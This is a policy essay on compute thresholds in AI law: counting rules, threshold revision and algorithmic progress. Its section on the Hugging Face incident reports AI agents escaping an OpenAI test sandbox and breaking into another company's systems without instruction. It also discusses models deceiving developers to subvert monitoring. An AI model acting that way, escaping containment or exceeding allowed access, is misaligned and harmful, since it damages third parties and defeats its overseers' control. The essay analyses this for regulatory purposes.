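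When another company fine-tunes a model, the main question is who takes on the duties. Making every modifier responsible for the whole total would impose heavy obligations on small firms that changed very little, but exempting them all would let a company transform a model while the original developer, who may know nothing about it, remained the only provider. The Commission treats a modifier as a new provider if it uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too.

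The Commission's consultation draft set a fixed threshold. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, anyone who modified a systemic-risk model would have become a provider if the modification used one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, which was 3 × 10²⁵ operations according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Commission changed to a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more computation in a larger model.

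The one-third threshold is very high for the largest models. Someone modifying a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could use almost 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP without becoming a provider, about 17 times the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk for a new model. Several companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, and all stay below the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one-third. It calls the figure an "indicative criterion" for a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could still act on a modification that uses little compute but makes a model much more dangerous.

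### Who crosses the threshold

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 1 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, including generating the answers. It also uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ to generate private training data with one of its older models, which took 6 × 10²⁴ to train. A second company then fine-tunes the new model with 2 × 10²⁴. The table compares the totals under several accounting rules with the same threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although SB 53's actual threshold is ten times higher. Totals are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

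| Accounting rule | First company's model | After the second company's fine-tuning | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8.0 | 8.0 | Neither company |
| Commission's guidelines | 10.5 | 12.5 | First company |
| Commission's guidelines, if the first company publishes the data | 9.0 | 11.0 | Neither company |
| Commission's guidelines, but also counting the older model's training | 16.5 | 18.5 | First company |
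| SB 53's listed stages | 9.0 | 11.0 | Probably neither company |

Under the Commission's rule, the synthetic data puts the first company over the threshold. The company may not have planned for that data when it estimated its compute before pre-training, which is why the Commission tells developers to keep checking. The second company avoids becoming a provider because its 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is less than one-third of 10.5 × 10²⁴. If the first company publishes the data, its total falls below the threshold, although the model is the same. Erben and colleagues would also arrive at 9 × 10²⁴, since they exclude reusable data. They would let the company leave out the details of its reinforcement learning, because that training makes up less than 20% of the total.

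In the SB 53 row, the fine-tuned model exceeds the threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and the second company used only 2 × 10²⁴. On the most natural reading, neither company is covered. A court could instead attribute the original run to the second company, because the law's definition of the model's total includes that run. A drafter should state whose computation counts.

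Secrecy about training compute can also change the result. Suppose the first company publishes its data, and so stays below the threshold, but does not disclose its training compute. If the second company cannot estimate that figure, the Commission uses one-third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², instead of one-third of the actual total. The second company has used 60 times that much, so it becomes a provider. Whether its model also exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP depends on the first company's undisclosed training compute.

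Companies may have to settle such questions with officials privately. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office would begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on that date. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

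### Computation after training

None of these totals includes the computation used to run the finished model. A model can improve an answer by writing out intermediate steps, since each additional token gives it another pass through its parameters. It can also try a problem many times and keep the best result. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success and a program can recognise a correct answer, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed about 92% of the time. Tools help as well. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 performs significantly better with access to them, with no additional training.

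Adding inference to the training total would not fix this, because total inference mostly measures how much a model is used. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Making 50 attempts can produce a much better answer, but it takes only about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a billionth of the EU's threshold. A service that wrote a billion single answers a day would reach that threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 50 days without the model becoming any more capable.

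*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that governments should regulate inference directly. It suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation when answering. Ansari gives no experimental evidence for this hundredfold reduction, and it probably varies a great deal between tasks, since repeated attempts help most when correct answers are easy to check.

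Ansari assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring inference, verifying what a provider is running and enforcing restrictions. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. That is encouraging for a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but the rating doesn't measure whether the technology would produce evidence a regulator could trust. A second assessor rated seven of the mechanisms, giving five the same rating as Ansari and the other two more cautious ones. Ansari finds none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs the models itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the controls built into it.

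Inference compute does poorly on several of the tests for a usable trigger for legal duties. A developer cannot know before training how much computation customers will use on a task. A user can divide a large job among several accounts, and detecting this may require monitoring individual requests, which Ansari recognises as a greater threat to privacy than monitoring training runs. Regulators can do little to measure the use of models that people run on their own hardware. The proposals are more convincing as duties, such as keeping records of unusually large jobs, for commercial services that a regulator has already identified. A regulator could also require the developer to state how much inference compute and which tools it allowed during capability tests, so that a low score caused by too little compute is not mistaken for low capability.

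## Choosing a compute threshold and keeping it current

After deciding which computation to count, a legislature has to decide how much of it triggers a duty. For the most advanced models, lawmakers have chosen either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. No experiment shows that models become dangerous at either number. In late 2023, when the EU's negotiators settled on 10²⁵ and the White House on 10²⁶, outside estimates put only a couple of models, including GPT-4, above the lower threshold and none above the higher one. The EU's threshold therefore covered the largest models of the day, while the American one would first apply to the next generation.

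### The thresholds so far

The table lists the main thresholds, the duties that come with them and who can change the number. The last row is a proposal from the *Advanced AI Framework* by Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What crossing it brings | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and red-teaming | Secretary of Commerce |
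| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | A rebuttable presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³, if the model can generate language, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | European Commission |
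| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency reports and incident reports, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties on safety plans and incidents | State legislature |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | 10²⁵, if the developer also has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Tests for four catastrophic risks, published results, outside evaluation and a security programme | A government agency, with a review at least once a year |

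The executive order had a lower threshold for biology because models of DNA or proteins are far smaller than chatbots but might still help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before it had applied to many models.

SB 53 has two tiers. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply.

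New York began with a broader bill. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, its threshold combined 10²⁶ FLOP with a training cost of about $100 million, and it also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million. The governor later negotiated amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

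Congress could override all of them. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would block for three years after enactment any state law that specifically regulates AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it yet.

### How many models each threshold covers

A regulator needs to know how many models it will have to supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. Both are 90% ranges. The paper projects the total compute available for training and divides it between large and small runs in roughly the same proportions as in past years.

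Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. From that count, the forecast implies an average of about 20 to 80 new models a year, with the number rising each year. The EU's workload may be smaller because the Commission treats all versions from one pre-training run as a single model. But any public count misses models. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database had no compute figure, and that many of those were the newest leading models.

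Based on the two ranges, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would only about double the number of models covered by the end of 2028. The extra models would still mean substantial work for an agency, but far less than the tenfold difference in the thresholds suggests.

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because training runs keep growing. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold about every 19 months. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 94 times the EU's threshold and 9 times California's.

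The alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest training run. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one to date would capture a steady and manageable 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest model, that threshold would now be 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as the one in SB 53.

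A relative threshold has practical problems, though. A developer would have to know its competitors' training compute, which most of them keep secret, and could not be sure before training whether the duties would apply. One company could also change other companies' obligations. If somebody trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10²⁷ and GPT-6 Astra would no longer be covered, although its capabilities had not changed. A regulator could reduce these problems by collecting confidential compute figures and publishing a new threshold once a year, which would apply only to training runs that begin after it is published.

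The choice between the two also depends on what the threshold is for. If lawmakers want to watch the largest models because new abilities tend to appear there first, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. If they want to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as better algorithms let developers reach that ability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that an ability first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP and that the compute it requires halves every year. After two years, a model could have it at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold and above the EU's. Meanwhile, the largest training runs would have grown about 18-fold. A single threshold can't follow both trends, and a statute that doesn't state its purpose gives officials no guidance on which way to move it.

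### Who revises the number

The AI Act is ambiguous about whether its compute threshold should rise or fall over time. The Commission can amend the threshold to reflect "the state of the art", and the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Both provisions suggest raising the threshold as the largest models improve. But the Act also lists improvements in algorithms as a reason for amendment, and those would justify lowering the threshold.

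The Commission's July 2025 guidelines still used 10²⁵. Rebuttals and individual designations can correct a model's classification without changing the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish, and keep up to date, a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk.

California made its threshold harder to change. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed that power to address opposition, excluded models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. In the findings included in the text of SB 53 on AGORA, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may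 be needed". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Before SB 53 passed, the Institute for Law & AI argued in an April 2025 commentary that any threshold will become obsolete and that drafters should therefore make definitions quick and easy to update. The best argument for leaving the decision to the legislature is that the threshold determines who has to obey the law, so an agency that can change it at will can extend its own authority. Anthropic tries to meet this concern in its proposal by combining an annual agency review with procedural and judicial safeguards. The legislature could also let an agency move the threshold only within a set range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and require a new law to go outside it.

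### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack another company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

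SB 53 had been in force since January 1. It gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to notify the Office of Emergency Services. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", which could mean the compute threshold or the definition of an incident.

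The legal definition of a critical safety incident was probably enough to exclude the Hugging Face incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies four kinds of critical safety incident, worded identically in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and no such harm occurred at Hugging Face.

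The fourth kind requires no injury, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think it is uncertain whether each condition was met, and that the last is the hardest to satisfy. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to complete the task. A break-in that injured nobody and did limited financial damage also falls far short of mass casualties.

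The exception for evaluations is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Arnold and Llerena read it narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better than that of KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether the models would deceive the company or attack a real target.

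The compute threshold may have mattered as well. SB 53 requires reports only about incidents involving models above 10²⁶ FLOP. In a December statement, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the incident outside the rules, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The claim could be true if both models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but large labs generally keep such figures secret. Arnold and Llerena do not mention compute among the reasons the law might not apply.

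Changing one part of the law at a time separates the two explanations. If California had lowered its threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and kept its definition of an incident, OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in was not reportable. If California had kept its threshold but required reports of any unauthorised attack on an outside company, the incident would have been reportable as long as one of the two models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The definition is therefore the more important problem, and the compute threshold may be a second one. Anthropic's June proposal lowers the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and covers stolen model weights even if nobody is hurt, but it leaves the same gap in the definition because it repeats California's wording on deception almost exactly.

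OpenAI responded to the hack by asking California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In November 2026 the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by its Government Operations Agency with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and widen incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown of a model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendation on incident reporting addresses the gap that Arnold and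 Llerena identified. The governor's summary does not mention the compute threshold.

Assembly Bill 1, introduced on December 7, would change both parts of the law. It would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which strongly supports the bill. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that the bill would also lower the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from 50 to one. That change alone would not cover a break-in that injured nobody, but the article adds that the bill would require companies to disclose incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The office of the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, considers it unclear whether current law required a report on any of the past year's incidents. The legislature can take up the bill in January.

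By contrast, the incident was reportable under the EU AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), an article by two legal scholars. The article notes that OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents", which include those that lead, directly or indirectly, to serious harm to property or to breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. An incident can qualify without deception or any sign of catastrophic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

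The lower compute threshold may have helped, because a model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would fall under the EU's duty but not California's. According to the article, however, future incidents may not be reportable. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU, so it is less certain whether it applies to a model that a company only uses internally.

### Advanced models below 10²⁶ FLOP

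In his statement explaining the Hugging Face incident, McCandlish also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some considerably less, and that these included models that advanced the state of the art. He thinks many recent gains came from better algorithms, so compute tracks progress less closely than people expected.

Anthropic had said something similar in early 2025. According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), the company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not reached 10²⁶ FLOP and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. If most of its models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP more than a year later, the growth in training compute has been a poor guide to when Anthropic's models would cross that threshold.

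The disclosure is limited because "most" and "less than" give no figure for any particular model. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) links to a clarification from McCandlish that the totals include post-training, which removes one obvious way they could mislead. Another participant guesses that the largest Claude models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is consistent with the statement. Outsiders cannot check either the clarification or the guess.

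Even so, the statement exposes a weakness in SB 53. A single model above 10²⁶ FLOP makes Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue puts it in the stricter tier. But the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents apply only to "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold. If Anthropic released a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an incident occurred, the law would not require a report on that model, although it would still regulate the company. Adding a revenue or spending test would not fix this. A drafter could instead use the threshold to identify the developer and apply the duties to that developer's most capable models, whatever compute they used.

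A relative threshold would not have solved the problem either. A tenth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold set there would miss the Claude models that used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover more of them but might still miss efficient models from other companies, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Anthropic has an interest in this debate. It supported SB 53, and it now wants a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish said the lower number would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though he acknowledged that it can't see its competitors' data. That is some evidence that the proposal is sincere. But claiming to get better models from less compute also helps Anthropic attract customers and investors. And Anthropic already publishes safety frameworks and test results, so rules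 requiring competitors to do the same would add less work for it than for them. These interests don't make the disclosure false, but they are a reason for a regulator to ask for the actual figures before relying on it.

### Objections to thresholds, and the filter argument

Sara Hooker made the broadest case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She was then leading the research lab of Cohere, which trains smaller models than the largest developers do. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so a government that sets a fixed threshold is claiming to know more than it does.

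Part of Hooker's evidence is that newer, smaller models often outperform older, larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B, which had more than 22 times as many parameters. By the short formula, Falcon 180B took only roughly five times as much compute (about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against 7 × 10²³), because Meta trained its model on far more data. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against parameter thresholds than against compute thresholds. But a compute threshold set between the two models would still cover the worse one and miss the better one, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that something similar is happening among the most advanced models.

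Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that change with each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures of risk. Changing the thresholds this way brings back the problems of relative thresholds. Combining measures is close to what the EU does when it considers designating a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Governor Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that by focusing on the most expensive and largest models, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security". In 2025 he signed SB 53, which had a threshold of the same size. Its duties were lighter, so covering the wrong models mattered less, but his objection about the models a threshold misses still applied.

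In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour, and blamed it for a wave of state rules that he said was damaging start-ups. The strength of this objection depends on a rule's threshold and exemptions. Few small companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and those with revenue below $500 million avoid SB 53's heavier duties. The EU's rules on systemic risk have no such revenue test, and a well-funded start-up could pay for a run at their threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, especially as chips improve and the price falls. Anthropic's proposal also uses 10²⁵ FLOP but exempts companies with modest revenue and research spending.

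Exemptions do less to reduce the burden of having many different laws. A start-up may need legal advice in several states just to confirm that none of those states' rules apply to it. This is an argument for common definitions or a federal law, but the same problem would arise with a threshold based on revenue or test results.

Thresholds can also lead companies to change their behaviour to avoid regulation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a concern that companies will train just below 10²⁶ FLOP or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. When better algorithms let a developer build an advanced model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, it gives up little by staying below the threshold.

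Supporters of thresholds mostly reply, as Heim and Koessler do, that compute is only a first filter. The Institute for Law & AI also prefers to combine compute with other measures. This reply is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover some models unnecessarily.

The filter argument is much weaker for dangerous models that the threshold misses, because those models never undergo the later tests. Anyone who relies on the argument should therefore prefer a low threshold with light initial duties, and should give someone the power to add models that fall below the threshold. The Commission has that power under the AI Act. In California, the legislature removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition, so no official can currently bring a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP under SB 53, however capable it is. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing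 the law, lists choosing which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

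## Measuring improvements in algorithms

If regulators could measure improvements in algorithms, they could adjust compute thresholds accordingly or regulate the algorithms themselves. But outsiders can rarely observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers mostly infer it from finished models, and their estimates of the yearly reduction in compute needed to reach a given level of performance range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

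### What an inspector could see

Studies of "algorithmic progress" usually cover the architecture, the training method and the selection of training data, because it is hard to tell from finished models whether an improvement came from a better method or better text. Some also include more efficient use of hardware, which saves time and money but doesn't reduce the number of operations. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) separated the two effects in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible. Between 2024 and 2026, nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations. Other improvements made training only about 1.1 times faster, though the original code already used the chips efficiently.

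This research can also require little equipment. Entrants in the contest train a model with about 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips. A new training method can be a few lines of code, so officials cannot trace it physically as they could a large data centre.

An inspector with access to a developer's code could read the architecture, the training settings and the data-filtering rules, and see what had changed since the last model. But the inspector could not tell from the code how much compute each change saved. Heim and Koessler consider architecture and training algorithms hard to quantify because their parts interact. For example, a certain number of layers might work well with one learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the parameters) and badly with another.

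In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested well-known improvements to algorithms. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that the improvements would cut compute 21.7-fold, but together they cut it only 7.9-fold. To measure a new method properly, an inspector would have to train models with and without it, and at several sizes, because some methods help only when the developer uses a lot of compute.

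Developers have good reason to resist such inspections, because an agency that held the code that gives a developer its advantage would be an obvious target for spies. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models and found that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to get the same score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

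Other methods spread too easily for a rule to contain them. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and a competitor who learns only that something is possible may work out how to do it. To enforce a rule against a published method, officials would have to inspect the code of every developer who might have read about it.

### Fitting a rate to past models

Researchers therefore usually choose a level of performance and measure how much less compute later models need to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early example from OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

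Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did something similar for text. They collected the prediction errors of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. Few of these models had the same error, so the researchers could not simply compare pairs. They started instead from a scaling law:

error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model was, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the data. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow by a fixed percentage each year. If effective parameters double in two years, for example, a new model with one billion parameters performs like a two-year-old model with two billion. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth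 rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of the two effective quantities.

In the best fit, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which most people round to three, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the estimate in its baseline.

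The method covers only pre-training and counts gains from better data as gains from algorithms. It also assumes that all developers' methods are equally good at any given date. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026), this assumption could make the estimated rate much too high or much too low. A recalculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

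### Gains that depend on scale

Extending the trend found by Ho and colleagues over nine years gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but they did not directly observe a gain of that size between any two models. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible. Those they tested in small models improved efficiency by less than tenfold in total, and published estimates for other inventions added less than another tenfold.

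They then compared transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimated that the switch to early transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. A better balance between parameters and data reduced it another 3.7-fold, and all the remaining changes 2.6-fold. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

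Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how a single invention can look like continuous algorithmic progress. If a developer adopts the transformer and then trains a larger model every year, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM of equal compute keeps growing without any new invention. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of dense transformers.

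Once every developer uses transformers, the switch from LSTMs cannot further reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so it cannot make a threshold any more outdated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case where a better algorithm does nothing for a developer that lacks the compute to use it. If most progress depended on compute in this way, a threshold would become outdated more slowly than the threefold rate implies.

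The evidence for that is suggestive at best. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying their results to modern models means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test post-training or better data.

### The newest estimates

Improvements in data seem to matter a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using a published method and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold relative to 2019, and the newest method reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. This rate is probably too low for large models because the experiments were too small to capture many scale-dependent gains. The experiments also left out synthetic data and new material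 written by experts.

*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each score on an index of ten benchmarks, tracked how the least compute needed to reach it fell over time. The median rate across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. But the rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, so the average depends heavily on a few models. One commenter objected that newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models replace some training compute with inference compute, but still expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold over the following year. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

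Between these extremes, Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho finds even that figure puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual rate would make the later model's methods nearly a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Better data may explain much of the gap. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

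The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated to larger runs | 2.1-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 years |
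| Ho and colleagues, rounded | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| Scher, median | Matching existing benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Matching existing benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

At the threefold rate, a model trained in two years' time with compute close to the EU's threshold would be as capable as one that just crosses California's threshold today. At the 60-fold rate, it would need less than the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

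Scher's definition is the most relevant to a threshold meant to catch a particular ability, because it measures how soon someone else can reproduce that ability with less compute. Mertens and colleagues also found that the least compute needed for a low score on their test fell rapidly, by 50-fold in roughly two years among major developers and by almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. These reductions may partly reflect help from larger "teacher" models, whose compute the figures omit, and a low score is a poor guide to the abilities that worry regulators.

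### Three ways to adjust the rules

A legislature could lower the threshold on a schedule, but any error in the assumed rate would compound. If it assumed that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, it would lower the threshold 27-fold over three years. The threshold would then be seven times too low if the true annual rate were 1.57-fold, and 37 times too high if it were tenfold.

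*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold. The panel could lower it whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models. This is a clear improvement because it relies on observation instead of a forecast. However, the panel could act only after a developer had built the more efficient model, and it would need an honest compute figure from that developer.

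Lowering the threshold also extends the rules to smaller organisations. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $700,000 and 10²³ about $70,000, which many universities could afford. Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve, since society may become better at defending itself against a given ability. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that the approach would probably fail altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

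A second response is to count "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with methods five times as efficient as the reference would count as 10²⁶. The result depends on which reference is used. With the multipliers from Gundlach and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP has an effective compute of 2.6 × 10²² relative to a dense transformer and at least 4 × 10²⁵ relative to an LSTM. The first figure is far below the EU's threshold and the second is above it.

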